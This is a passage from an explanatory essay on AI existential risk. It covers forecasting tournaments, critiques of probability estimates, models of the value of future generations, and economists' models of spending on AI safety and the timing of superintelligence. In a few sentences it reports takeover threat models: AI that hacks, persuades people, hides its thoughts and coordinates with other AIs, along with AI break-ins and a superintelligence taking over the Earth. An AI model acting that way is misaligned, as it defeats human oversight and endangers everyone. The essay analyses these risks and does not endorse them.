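| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

The median expert put the chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 at 15 per cent if progress is rapid. The institute also calculated the share of the total risk that each expert attributed to AI, and the median share was about two-thirds with rapid progress and 30 per cent with slow progress. In their written reasons, optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress raises the risk because it leaves less time to adapt, but they disagreed about whether smaller accidents would prompt governments to act before anything killed a tenth of humanity.

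These figures are for catastrophe, not extinction, which would presumably be less likely. The experts' estimates seem to have risen surprisingly little since 2022. The tournament's AI experts had put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 12 per cent without assuming rapid progress, and the new panel gave only 10 per cent when told to assume it. The most likely explanation is that the institute asked different people, which is a good reason not to read much into differences between expert medians.

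The panel was much less divided on smaller disasters. Experts gave a 62 per cent chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050, while superforecasters gave 70 per cent and the public 35 per cent. Superforecasters therefore thought AI was likely to do serious harm, and the big disagreement of 2022 was about how severe the harm would be.

### What insiders say

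Several people close to the technology have given much higher numbers. Hubinger's estimate is more than one in ten within a decade, though *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that he thinks the risk from today's systems is low. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (2026), Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist of Britain's AI Security Institute, puts the chance that smarter-than-human AI kills everyone at about 50 per cent. He thinks an AI could do it by hacking, persuading people, hiding its thoughts and coordinating with other AI systems, all skills close to what companies already train for. He does not claim the figure is precise. He mainly argues that researchers will not settle the basic disagreements before it is too late to change course, and he wants a pause now.

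These are personal judgements over different periods, since Hubinger's covers ten years and Irving's has no time limit. Many people who work on AI safety also chose the job because they were already worried. Other specialists see the same events as a more familiar problem. In *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight*, Hall (2026) quotes Artem Dinaburg, a computer security researcher who declines to predict the future. He says that this summer's break-ins by AI models were generally security incidents, and that better security practice may be the more attainable place to start.

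Some outsiders have no firm estimate. The mathematician Timothy Gowers joined the advisory panel of a new AI safety institute because he did not know how worried to be. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, Gowers (2026) reasons that mathematicians would save more than eight million lives in expectation if they could lower the chance of extinction by 0.1 per cent. Alexander put the chance of extinction from AI at 33 per cent before he read the tournament's results. He felt he ought to defer to them, and trying to do so brought his estimate down to 20 or 25 per cent.

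### The case against using these numbers

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) that governments should ignore all such figures. They object to restricting what people may do because of a number that nobody can justify. They don't object to forecasting in general, and Narayanan is one of the people behind the 2025 panel. A government that wants to ban the open release of AI models, for example, would have to explain to the people who would lose from the ban why the danger is real, and citing a forecaster's estimate of 10 per cent would not explain that.

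Narayanan and Kapoor see only three ways to support a probability. One is to start from past cases, as a car insurer does with the records of similar drivers. The cases never match perfectly, but for cars the choice of records might change the estimate by 20 per cent, which insurers can tolerate. For AI, people have tried using the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these is evidence about whether anyone will build a superintelligence or lose control of it.

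Forecasters can also calculate a probability from a theory, as they do for asteroids. Astronomers have recorded thousands of small impacts, from which they can estimate how often large ones occur, and physicists can estimate how large an impact would have to be to ruin harvests worldwide. Nothing similar exists for AI, whose future depends on inventions and politics. Some researchers have estimated how much computing AGI will need by assuming that it needs as much as a human brain. That assumption is much shakier than any in the asteroid calculation, and even if it were true, it would not help estimate whether people could control AGI.

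The remaining basis for an estimate is the forecaster's own judgement, which Narayanan and Kapoor call "feelings dressed up as numbers". They note that in the 2022 tournament a quarter of the AI experts put the probability of extinction at 12 per cent or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters gave figures at least a hundred times lower. The written reasons contained no special models or evidence, only speculation that anyone might offer about superintelligent machines. Narayanan and Kapoor's most original point is that a good track record, which superforecasters can cite in politics, does not make up for the lack of an argument, because mistakes about rare events barely affect ordinary forecasting scores.

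### Two forecasters

Suppose that two forecasters, F and G, know the true probability of each of many events, and that these probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. F always reports the true probability. G does too, except that G never reports less than 1 per cent, so when the true probability is one in a million, G reports one in a hundred. F is the better forecaster, and G overstates the probability of such an event, which is the kind at issue here, by a factor of 10,000.

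F and G will have almost the same scores, because G differs from F on only one event in a hundred and loses very little on those. Under the logarithmic score, which is the logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to what happened, F's average advantage per question is about ε²/4, where ε is G's floor. For a floor of 0.01, that is 0.000025. Luck makes the score on a single question vary by a few tenths, which is thousands of times F's advantage. Averaging over N questions shrinks the effect of luck, but only in proportion to √N. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that it would take on the order of 1/ε⁴ forecasts, or a hundred million, to be 95 per cent sure of seeing F score better. With the Brier score, which is based on squared errors, it would take about 1/ε⁶, or a trillion.

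The example needs a trillion forecasts, more than anyone will ever make, because F and G answer different questions, nearly all of them about events that are not rare. If they answered the same questions, most of the luck would affect them equally, and about 100,000 questions would be enough using the logarithmic score. If every question also concerned an event with a true chance below 1 per cent, about 1,000 would be enough. A simpler test needs even fewer. If a forecaster gives a 1 per cent chance to each of 300 unrelated events and none of them happens, the forecasts are probably too high, because if they were right, there would be only about a 5 per cent chance of that result.

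Researchers could test how well people predict rare events by collecting hundreds of questions about unlikely coups or bank failures, though hardly anyone has done it. But no test can include cases that resemble extinction by AI, and someone who is good at predicting coups may have no special insight into superintelligence. The lack of comparable cases is therefore a more serious objection than the need for a hundred million forecasts.

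Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the published estimates are too high, because people who think AI is world-changing are more likely to study it, and because scoring rules heavily penalize forecasters who call something impossible when it then happens. They add that a forecaster who finds a wide range of probabilities plausible scores best by reporting the average, which can be far above the probability the forecaster thinks most likely. As with the flawed safety reports, a small chance that the risk is large can account for most of the estimate. The average is still the correct figure for weighing expected losses, though it may seem exaggerated.

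### Replies

Narayanan and Kapoor also say that restricting AI development would be unnecessary and would probably increase existential risk. A reader commenting on the essay asked how they could know this. If no one can estimate the risk, no one can be confident that a restriction would raise it, and a policy meant to suit many possible levels of risk should also work if the level is high. Narayanan and Kapoor hold that the burden of proof falls on whoever wants to limit other people's freedom. This is a reasonable principle for a democracy and the strongest part of their case, but it gives no reason to think that the danger is small.

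Another reply is that a government deciding whether to restrict AI relies on some estimate of the risk, even if it never states one. Suppose a restriction would do as much harm as a million deaths, perhaps by delaying new medicines, and would cut the chance of extinction by a tenth. If we count only the eight billion people now alive, the restriction is worth having when the chance of extinction without it is above one in 800. A government that weighs expected deaths and rejects the restriction is acting as if the chance were lower, or as if the restriction wouldn't work. Stating the threshold at least shows what people need to argue about, and that they don't always need a precise estimate, since the superforecasters' 0.38 per cent and the experts' 3 per cent are both above one in 800. But they do need some reason to trust that the true figure is not a thousand times smaller, and here Narayanan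 and Kapoor's criticism is hard to answer.

A low forecast can also be a poor argument against acting, because it may assume that people will act to reduce the risk. Some of the 2022 participants gave low figures because they expected regulation to succeed, or expected people to keep AI away from critical systems. A government needs to know how much a given policy would change the risk, which can't be determined from an overall probability of catastrophe.

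The dispute over probabilities matters much less for cheap measures. When the organisers asked participants in 2022 how they would divide an extra $10,000 among efforts to prevent existential catastrophes, both experts and superforecasters gave AI the largest share. Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to choose policies that help even if the risk is negligible, so they propose resilience. The dispute matters more for expensive or coercive measures, such as the pause Irving wants, because they are justified only if the risk is fairly high.

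Both sides agree that forecasters can usefully predict events near enough that people will live to see the outcome. The panel was asked about one such event, an AI disaster with 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. If one happens by 2050, the panel thinks there is an even chance that it will happen by 2035. Such a disaster would test the claim that smaller accidents lead governments to act in time, which some of the lower estimates depend on, though it would not settle how likely extinction is.

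## The value of future generations

If only deaths count, a disaster that kills all eight billion people now alive is about 1 per cent worse than one that kills 99 per cent of them. Many philosophers think the difference is far greater, because extinction would also prevent every later generation from existing. If they are right, a government could have good reason to spend heavily to prevent a very unlikely catastrophe, and it would matter less whether the experts or the superforecasters are closer to the truth about AI.

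### Parfit's war and Bostrom's rule

In 1984 the philosopher Derek Parfit compared three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of humanity, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He believed that most people see the largest difference between peace and the first war, but he thought the difference between the two wars was much larger. Civilisation began only a few thousand years ago and the Earth will remain habitable for at least another billion years, so if anyone survives, nearly all of human history may still be to come.

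Bostrom estimated how many lives humanity's future might contain. If the Earth can support a billion people at a time for a billion years, and each of them lives for a century, there will be 10¹⁶ more lives, or ten million billion. Settling other star systems would allow at least 10³⁴ years of human life, and running minds on computers would allow 10⁵⁴ years.

Suppose a project lowers the chance of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point, or 10⁻⁸. Even using the smallest of these figures, 10¹⁶ lives, the project saves 10⁸ (a hundred million) lives in expectation, meaning on average across the possible outcomes. By this reckoning, it is better than a project certain to save 99 million people now alive.

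Bostrom therefore proposed that anyone acting out of impersonal concern for humanity should maximise the probability of an OK outcome, meaning one without an existential catastrophe. He calls this rule "maxipok" and describes it as a rule of thumb, since other things matter too. It differs from choosing the action with the best worst case. Some risk of extinction will always remain, so the worst case is always extinction, and people who planned only for that would have reason just to enjoy their remaining time.

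Parfit's comparison assumes that the survivors of the first war would recover. *Is Extinction Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?*, a chapter by Alexandrie and Eden (2025) that the philosopher Richard Chappell highlights in *Rule High Stakes In, Not Out* (2025), shows that in standard population models they might not. In those models, a disaster that shrinks the workforce, capital and everything else used in production by the same proportion permanently shrinks the population by that proportion too. If Parfit's first war did this, it would prevent 99 per cent of all future lives, and most people would be right that the difference between peace and that war is the larger one. Alexandrie and Eden warn against taking their calculations at face value, and a war would leave the land, so it would not shrink everything used in production by the same proportion.

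### Why high risk can make survival worth less

The philosopher David Thorstad accepts, for the sake of argument, that future people count fully and that we should maximise expected value. He still argues, in *High risk, low reward*, that the more dangerous someone thinks the world is, the less they should expect to gain by getting humanity through this century.

His simplest model, which he takes from the philosopher Toby Ord, has three assumptions. Each century that humanity survives has the same value, v. Each century carries the same risk of extinction, r. Nothing of value follows extinction. The chance of surviving i centuries is then (1 − r)ⁱ, and the expected value of the future is

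V = v[(1 − r) + (1 − r)² + (1 − r)³ + …] = v(1 − r)/r

The future is worth only 4v if the risk is 20 per cent per century, but 999v if the risk is 0.1 per cent.

Now suppose a project cuts this century's risk by a fraction f, from r to (1 − f)r, and leaves later risks unchanged. The chance of surviving this century rises by fr. Survival brings v for this century plus V for the rest, because people at the start of the next century will be in the same position as we are now. Together these come to v + v(1 − r)/r, which simplifies to v/r. The project is therefore worth

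fr × v/r = fv

The value of cutting this century's risk by a given proportion does not depend on how high the risk is. Halving it is worth half a century of human life whether it falls from 20 to 10 per cent or from 2 to 1, and removing it entirely is worth one century. When the risk is higher, a project can remove more danger, but humanity will probably not survive as long afterwards, because it faces the same danger in every later century. If we measure the cut in percentage points, a higher starting risk makes it less valuable. Cutting the risk by a tenth of a point is worth half a century of human life if the risk is 0.2 per cent, but only half a year if it is 20 per cent.

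Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, points out that for the project to be worth Bostrom's hundred million lives, it would have to give humanity an extra 10⁻⁸ chance of surviving for the whole billion years, or ten million centuries. If the risk is constant, even a 10⁻⁸ chance of lasting that long requires a risk below about two in a million per century. Many people in the field put this century's risk at 15 to 20 per cent, about 100,000 times higher.

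Later centuries might be worth more than this one, because they might have more people with better lives. If value grows linearly, so that the Nth century is worth N times as much as the present one, a cut of f is worth fv/r. If it grows with the square of N, the cut is worth fv(2 − r)/r². A 10 per cent cut in this century's risk then has these values:

| Risk per century | Constant value | Linear growth | Quadratic growth |
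|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.1v | 0.5v | 4.5v |
| 2% | 0.1v | 5v | 495v |
| 0.2% | 0.1v | 50v | 49,950v |
| 0.02% | 0.1v | 500v | 5 million v |

Growth strengthens the case for prevention most if people expect humanity to survive long enough to enjoy it, so the very large numbers are all in the rows with low risk. Making the project more powerful also does little to strengthen the case if the risk is high. With constant value and a risk of 20 per cent, cutting the risk by a tenth in *every* century would be worth only five-ninths of v, because humanity would still face an 18 per cent risk each century.

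### The time of perils

A pessimist can escape this result by arguing that the danger is temporary. The time of perils hypothesis holds that existential risk is high now but will fall to a very low level if humanity survives the present period. Suppose the risk is r for N centuries, including this one, and then a much lower r′ for ever. Cutting this century's risk by f is now worth

fv[1 − (1 − r)ᴺ] + fr(1 − r)ᴺ⁻¹ × v(1 − r′)/r′

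The first part is the gain during the dangerous period and can never exceed v. The second is the extra chance of reaching safety multiplied by the value of a safe future, and this part can be very large. For a 10 per cent cut and a present risk of 20 per cent, Thorstad gives these values:

| Later risk per century | 2 dangerous centuries | 10 dangerous centuries | 50 dangerous centuries |
|---|---|---|---|
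| 1% | 1.6v | 0.4v | 0.1v |
| 0.1% | 16v | 2.8v | 0.1v |
| 0.01% | 160v | 26.9v | 0.1v |

He compares this to a person with a 20 per cent chance of dying each day. If the danger lasts for a weekend and a long life follows, it makes sense to spend a great deal on surviving Saturday. If the danger lasts a year, the person will almost certainly die anyway and should try to enjoy the time left.

In *The Value of Existential Risk Mitigation*, Muñoz Morán tested many more combinations of risk pattern and value growth for the research organisation Rethink Priorities. Adding a second dangerous period some centuries later lowered the value of acting now by at most a quarter. When both the pattern of risk and the growth of value changed, the highest result was about a hundred million times the lowest. Most of the disagreement about how much future generations add to the case for prevention is therefore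 about facts, such as whether the danger will end.

### Could the danger end?

The astronomer Carl Sagan, who coined the phrase "time of perils", thought humanity had become powerful faster than it had become wise. Ord hopes that humanity will grow up and acquire virtues such as patience and unity. Thorstad finds this too vague to explain a fall in risk of a thousandfold or more. He notes that two countries each already contain more than 15 per cent of the world's people, so joining every country into one state would multiply the number of people those two governments care about by less than seven. But he underrates unity, which could also end the arms races that lead separate countries to take risks none of them wants.

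In *The Time of Perils and a World System of Governance*, Jebari and Adler (2025) similarly argue that the main theories of international relations all give reason to expect global institutions that can settle disputes and reduce competition between great powers, and that such institutions would make extinction much less likely. The result of Thorstad's formula depends heavily on whether these institutions arrive in two centuries or twenty centuries.

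A world government might also do lasting harm. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) describes a hypothetical one that would reduce the risk of extinction from bioterrorism from 1 per cent to zero, but would make civilisation more authoritarian and 5 per cent less valuable for ever. The future would keep 99 per cent of its expected value without this government and 95 per cent with it, yet anyone following maxipok would accept it. A commenter on *Against Maxipok*, a forum post about the paper, replied that most permanent changes of this sort would themselves be existential catastrophes, because they would leave the future less than a tenth as good as it could have been. That may be true, but it makes the rule much harder to apply, since people would have to judge which political arrangements ruin the future.

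Settling other planets would protect people against asteroids and supervolcanoes, which are unlikely to strike two planets in quick succession. But Ord puts the total risk of existential catastrophe this century at one in six, and the risk from natural causes at one in 10,000. Thorstad doubts that a few colonists on Mars could stop a superintelligence able to take over the Earth, or that people who could spread a lethal disease here would be unable to send it there. Colonies light years apart would have years to prepare for a threat from one another, but they probably won't exist for many millennia. Leopold Aschenbrenner's model of economic growth also predicts that the period of high risk will be temporary, because richer societies have more reason to pay for safety.

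Thorstad's paper leaves out AI, which may be the most important case. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, an essay criticising his work, distinguishes dangers that continue for as long as people are exposed to them, such as nuclear war, from dangers that people pass through once. Superintelligence may be the second kind. If humanity survives its arrival, a benign system might then suppress the other threats. The essay suggests, as a subjective judgement, a 5 or 10 per cent chance that something will secure humanity's long-term survival.

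Such safety could last a very long time. *Beyond Existential Risk* explains that digital agents could copy themselves exactly, keep backups in many places and reload old versions to check that their goals had not changed. They could indefinitely enforce a ban on biological weapons or maintain a tyranny. So superintelligence, the technology many pessimists fear most, is also their best reason to expect the danger to end. They can use this argument if they want to delay superintelligence until it is safe, but not if they want to ban it forever.

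### How likely must safety be?

Thorstad calls the arguments for a time of perils inconclusive. Chappell replies that they need not be conclusive, since a 1 per cent chance of enormous stakes is enough to make the expected stakes enormous. Suppose someone is 99 per cent sure that a 20 per cent risk will last for ever, but gives a 1 per cent chance that it will fall to one in a million after two centuries. If it does fall, a 10 per cent cut in the risk today is worth 16,000v. The expected value of the cut is therefore about 160v, nearly all of it from the 1 per cent chance that the risk falls.

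Thorstad (2025), in *Epistemics (Part 10)*, replies that 1 per cent is far too generous without new evidence. The hypothesis combines four claims: that risk is very high now, that it will fall within a few centuries, that it will fall at least ten-thousandfold, and that it will then stay low for perhaps a billion years. He does not think it obvious that the four together deserve even one chance in 100,000. He compares the hypothesis to a future in which everyone is tied up and forced to listen to Christmas carols, which nobody would give a 1 per cent chance merely because so much would be at stake. Chappell responds that the carol scenario is far less credible, that his 1 per cent was an illustration, and that the original paper never argued that the probability was negligible.

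Chappell seems right about the paper. The four claims also support each other more than Thorstad allows. Pessimists already accept the first, and anything that could reduce risk ten-thousandfold, such as a permanent system of enforcement, would probably also keep it low. But Thorstad is right that someone has to defend the probability, which is as hard to justify as the estimates of extinction from AI.

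Humanity could have a long future even without a sudden fall in the risk of extinction, because the yearly risk may already be low. The Stern Review, a British government report on the economics of climate change, assumed a 0.1 per cent chance of extinction each year. At that rate, humanity has less than one chance in 22,000 of surviving for 10,000 years. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng thinks the rate is at least ten times too high. Someone who finds rates of 0.1 and 0.01 per cent equally likely should put the chance of surviving that long at about 18 per cent, almost all of it from the lower rate. The longer humanity survives, the more likely it is that the lower rate was correct.

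A gradual decline in risk can also greatly increase the value of reducing risk today. Suppose the risk is one in five this century, one in six in the next, one in seven in the one after, and so on. If each century has the same value, a 10 per cent cut today is worth about 1.5v over the next billion years, which is still modest. If value also grows linearly, the same cut is worth about a million v, compared with 0.5v under constant risk. Value could hardly keep growing for that long unless humanity settled space, so this doesn't prove that the stakes are astronomical, but it does show how much Thorstad's result depends on the risk staying the same.

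### Ethical objections

All these calculations take the impersonal view. On a person-affecting view, people who never exist lose nothing, so Bostrom's 10¹⁶ lives do not count. Beckstead replies in *Global Priority Setting and Existential Risk* that this view has implausible implications about having children and about extinction. For example, if possible people never counted, a couple would have no reason, for the child's sake, to avoid conceiving a child certain to live in agony. Some defenders answer that misery counts against creating someone but happiness does not count in favour. On that view, however, any future that contains some miserable lives seems worse than no future at all, which few people believe.

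Economists commonly discount future benefits by several per cent a year. Even at 1 per cent, a life a thousand years from now counts about 1/21,000 as much as a life today. Many philosophers see no reason why a person's suffering should matter less because of when it occurs. They accept discounting for uncertainty, however, and Thorstad points out that a high risk of extinction can have much of the same effect. If that risk is 20 per cent per century, humanity has about an 11 per cent chance of lasting a thousand years and one chance in five billion of lasting ten thousand.

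Other people distrust any argument in which a tiny probability of vast value outweighs everything else, a pattern philosophers call "fanaticism". Beckstead, who otherwise defends counting future people fully, admits that if we simply maximise expected value, we should spend all our resources on any chance, however small, of an infinitely good outcome. He would avoid this by capping how good an outcome can be. Oddly, the value of preventing a disaster now would then depend partly on how much good had already happened in the distant past. With the cap, Beckstead thinks it is still plausible, but much less obvious, that reducing existential risk should come first.

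One could instead ignore probabilities below some threshold. The mathematician Émile Borel suggested one in a million, and the philosopher Bradley Monton one in two quadrillion. Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill reply that the relevant chances are not that small. They put the chance that a well-spent $1 billion would avert an existential catastrophe from AI at one in 100,000 or more. Sensible cyclists wear helmets to guard against a smaller risk of death, one in a million. But the Greaves and MacAskill figure covers only the chance of averting the catastrophe. Thorstad argues that an astronomical benefit also requires a time of perils, an enormous later population and the right ethical theory. If the first of these alone is given a 1 per cent chance, the combined chance falls to one in ten million, below Borel's threshold but far above Monton's.

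### Without astronomical stakes

Thorstad's simplest result, fv, still leaves a strong case for some prevention. If ten billion people live through each century, v is a trillion years of life, and cutting the total risk of extinction by a hundredth of its present level is worth ten billion years of life. The best global health charities save a year of life for about $100, so saving ten billion years at that price would cost $1 trillion. A programme that achieved the same cut in risk for less would be a better use of money than those charities. Because r cancels out, people who disagree about how large the risk is, such as superforecasters and more worried experts, could agree on this if they agreed that the programme would reduce the risk by that proportion.

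Actual programmes do less well, because each addresses only part of the danger. Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie estimated that a $250 billion programme that cut the risk of extinction from biological threats by 1 per cent would cost between 13 cents and $1,600 per year of life saved. Thorstad recalculated the cost, assuming a total risk of 20 per cent per century and counting only the effect on this century's risk. It came to between $250 and $1,000 on the highest estimate of the biological danger, and between $35,000 and about $3 million on two lower ones. Many governments value a year of life at tens of thousands of dollars, so some of these figures would still justify the spending, though the health charities would do more good with the same money.

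Bostrom's calculation implies that a tiny reduction in risk would justify almost any sacrifice, including years of delay to new medicines. If the stakes are not astronomical, governments have to weigh such sacrifices against what prevention achieves, and the case for prevention may rest largely on people now alive, who would die in a catastrophe. Thorstad grants that some measures may be worthwhile for these people alone, and he has some sympathy with Ord's complaint that the world spends more on ice cream than on reducing existential risk.

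## What people alive today stand to lose and gain

Governments already put a dollar value on preventing deaths among people now alive. When an American agency considers a safety rule, it values each expected death prevented at about $10 million, a figure called the value of a statistical life. Economists infer this figure from what people will pay, or give up in wages, to avoid small risks of dying. Anyone can apply it to extinction without taking a view about future generations. Living people have so much to lose that they should pay a great deal to make AI safer, but they may also have enough to gain from AI to justify accepting a large risk of dying from it.

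The American judge Richard Posner (2004) and Jason Matheny (2007) used the value of life to argue that people should be willing to pay a lot to avoid existential risks. Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley later argued that ordinary cost-benefit analysis can justify large spending on preventing catastrophes even if it gives future generations no weight.

### How much to spend

The most detailed attempt to quantify this for AI is *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, by the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025). Jones begins with Covid-19, which had a mortality rate of about 0.3 per cent. In response, Americans cut back their economic activity enough to lose nearly 4 per cent of a year's GDP. This shows that people will give up a lot to avoid a fairly small chance of death, though Jones doesn't claim that this was the right amount. At $10 million a life, avoiding a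 1 per cent chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than the roughly $85,000 the average American produces in a year. If the danger arrives once in the next 10 or 20 years, that comes to roughly 5 to 10 per cent of income a year.

These sums are what it would be worth to remove the whole risk, and money might remove only some of it. In Jones's model, a person divides income between consumption and safety for a period of about ten years. At the end of the period AI either kills everyone or doesn't, and the chance that it does depends on how much people have spent. The best division is the one at which another dollar of safety is worth exactly as much as another dollar of consumption. That gives

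s/(1 − s) = η × δ × V

Here s is the share of income that goes to safety, so the left side is the ratio of safety spending to consumption. On the right, δ is the risk of extinction and V is the value of a person's remaining life, measured in years of consumption. The average American consumes about $56,000 a year, so $10 million is about 180 years' worth. The effectiveness of spending, η, is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 per cent. Jones suggests 0.01 as a cautious value, along with a risk of 1 per cent, and gets

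0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8%

For the full model Jones has to say how the risk responds to any amount of spending. In the baseline, money can remove at most half of the 1 per cent risk, and spending one whole year's GDP would remove half of that removable part. The best policy is then to spend 15.8 per cent of GDP every year for ten years. Changing one assumption at a time gives these results:

| Assumption changed | Best spending (share of GDP) |
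|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 15.8% |
| The risk is 0.5% | 8.3% |
| The risk is 2% | 23.2% |
| Money can remove at most a fifth of the risk | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP removes a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3% |
| Future people count as much as one more present population | 29.5% |

Jones also ran 10 million simulations with values drawn at random, including risks anywhere from zero to 2 per cent. The best amount to spend on reducing the risk averaged 8.1 per cent of GDP, and it was at least 1 per cent in about two-thirds of the simulations. In 33 per cent it was zero, because the risk was very low, spending did little to reduce it, or both.

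### A check in dollars

The baseline result is hard to reconcile with Jones's starting value of $10 million per life. Spending 15.8 per cent of GDP for ten years would cost the average American about $134,000. In the model, this would lower the risk from 1 per cent to 0.67 per cent, a reduction worth about $33,000 at that value. Even eliminating the risk would be worth only $100,000.

The cause seems to be a mismatch of units in the March 2025 version of the paper, which shows up most clearly in Jones's rule for when to spend nothing. Roughly, the best amount is zero if

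ξ × T × W < 1

where ξ is the fraction of the removable risk that a year's GDP would remove, T is the number of years of spending, and W is what people would pay to be rid of the removable risk, in years of GDP. The baseline values are 0.5, 10 and 0.6, which multiply to 3, so spending looks well worthwhile. But if people spend for ten years they also bear the cost for ten years, so T should cancel out. Without it the product is 0.3, and the baseline assumptions justify spending nothing. The short calculation has the same problem, since its 1.8 per cent is a share of one year's consumption and amounts to 0.18 per cent a year over a decade. The simulations use the same formula, so their average is too high as well.

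This doesn't mean that governments should spend nothing, because the effectiveness of spending is a guess. Jones offers no evidence that a year's GDP would remove half of the removable risk, and it is hard to imagine what evidence there could be. The guess may well be far too pessimistic about the first few billion dollars. American GDP is about $29 trillion, so in Jones's baseline a $1 billion programme would lower the chance of extinction by about one in 8 million. In expectation, that would save about 40 American lives, worth $400 million. On Greaves and MacAskill's estimate of one chance in 100,000, the same programme would save 3,400 American lives in expectation, worth $34 billion, if the catastrophe it averted would have killed everyone. The two guesses differ by a factor of about 80, and the programme is worth its cost only on the second.

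Jones's curve has no cheap early gains, because each dollar removes the same fraction of whatever removable risk is left. On a neglected problem, the first researchers would probably find some inexpensive precautions, and later ones would find fewer. If so, a modest programme could be worth having even where Jones's formula gives zero.

The willingness-to-pay part of the argument holds up. Lowering the chance of extinction by a tenth of a percentage point is worth $10,000 to each American, or about $3.4 trillion in total, and people elsewhere would benefit too. So if a programme could achieve that for a trillion dollars, a government that cared only about its living citizens should fund it. But the value depends on the size of the risk. Removing the one-in-a-million risk that the median superforecaster in 2022 expected from AI by 2030 would be worth only $10 per person.

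### Riches and longer lives

The question of how much to pay for safety assumes that someone will build advanced AI. Jones had earlier asked whether to run the risk at all, in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023). In the paper's simplest model, which uses made-up numbers as an illustration, AI makes the economy grow by 10 per cent a year, but each year of using it carries a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone. People can stop using AI whenever they like and keep the wealth they have gained.

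They should continue as long as the extra growth is worth more than the lives at risk, which is true while

v < g/δ

where g is the growth rate, δ is the yearly risk, and v is the value of a year of life divided by a year's consumption. An American's year of life is worth about $250,000 and annual consumption is about $40,000 in this paper, so v is about 6 today. With growth of 10 per cent and a risk of 1 per cent, g/δ is 10. People should therefore use the AI until they are so rich that a year of life is worth ten times what they consume in it.

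How long people should run the AI depends on how quickly extra wealth loses its value to them. Economists often assume that each doubling of income adds the same amount to a person's welfare, however rich the person already is (logarithmic utility). On that assumption, people should run the AI for 40 years, which would make them 55 times richer if they survived but carry a one-in-three chance of extinction. If the value of extra consumption falls off somewhat faster (a risk aversion of 2 instead of 1), they should stop after four and a half years, when they would be 57 per cent richer and would have accepted a 4 per cent risk. If the AI is twice as dangerous, with a 2 per cent risk each year, the ratio of growth to risk (g/δ) is only 5, and people should never switch it on, even under logarithmic utility.

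With a risk aversion of 2, a person's welfare in this model is 7 − 1/c, where c is consumption and today's level is 1. Welfare is 6 now and can never exceed 7, so even unlimited wealth would justify at most a one-in-seven chance of death.

Jones's results are generally cautious, but much larger risks become tolerable if AI would cut death rates. Someone who could live twice as long at today's standard of living would get twice as much welfare in total, and might accept up to an even chance of death for it. Extra years are "in the same units" as the years at risk, as Jones puts it. Unlike extra money, they don't lose value as they add up. The poor also have more reason to gamble than the rich, because extra consumption is worth more to them.

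### Surgery or Russian roulette?

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares building superintelligence to a dangerous operation for a patient with severe heart disease. He thinks this is a better comparison than Russian roulette with everyone's lives, which critics of AI companies often use, because a person who refuses to play Russian roulette is safe, while a patient who refuses surgery will probably die of the disease. About 170,000 people die every day, many of them from ageing and illnesses that a superintelligence might learn to cure.

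Unlike Bostrom's earlier case for prevention, the new paper takes a person-affecting view, which here means considering only what is good for people alive today. It leaves for later the impersonal view, which also counts people who might exist in the future. The paper also assumes that everyone would have access to the medicine a successful superintelligence developed.

Without superintelligence, Bostrom reckons, the average person has about 40 years left. With it, medicine might hold everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old's, about 0.07 per cent a year, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If launching it has a probability x of killing everyone at once, it raises life expectancy as long as

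(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any x below about 97 per cent. Bostrom later said he had picked 1,400 somewhat arbitrarily, to show that life expectancy can go up even at high levels of risk.

The general condition is

x < 1 − (q₀ × m₁)/(q₁ × m₀)

where m₀ is the yearly chance of dying without superintelligence and m₁ the yearly chance after a successful launch. The quality of a year of life is q₀ before the launch and q₁ after it. In the example m₀ is 1/40, m₁ is 1/1,400, and the two qualities are equal.

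The tolerable risk falls quickly if the gain is smaller. If superintelligence gave people only 60 years instead of 40, the tolerable risk would be 33 per cent. It would rise to 67 per cent if those 60 years were twice as good as life today, and to 93 per cent if they were ten times as good.

The tolerable risk is also lower if people care less about years further in their future. If they discount those years at 3 per cent a year, today's 40 years count as about 18, and the 1,400 years as only about 33, because almost all of them are too far away to matter much. The tolerable risk then falls from 97 per cent to 44 per cent. The 97 per cent figure therefore depends on people caring as much about their thousandth year as about their next one.

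### How long to wait

The threshold compares launching now with never launching, but a launch can usually be delayed. Researchers can use the delay to make the system safer, much as a patient can postpone an operation until a better surgeon is available. Bostrom assumes that their work lowers the risk by the same percentage each year, while people go on dying at the usual rate.

If the initial risk is 20 per cent and falls by a tenth of its level each year, waiting one year lowers it by 2 percentage points. But about 2.5 per cent of people will die during that year, and four-fifths of them would have benefited from a launch, so waiting also causes a loss of 2 points. The gain and the loss are almost equal, so there is little reason to wait. If the initial risk is 50 per cent, the first year of waiting lowers it by 5 points and is clearly worthwhile.

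Written out in full, the best delay is

t = (1/r) × ln[p(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)]

where p is the initial risk and r is the rate at which it falls, expressed as a continuous rate. If the formula gives a negative number, people should launch at once. These are some of the results in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*:

| Yearly fall in the risk | Initial risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
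| 1% | Now | Now | Now | 14.3 years |
| 10% | Now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

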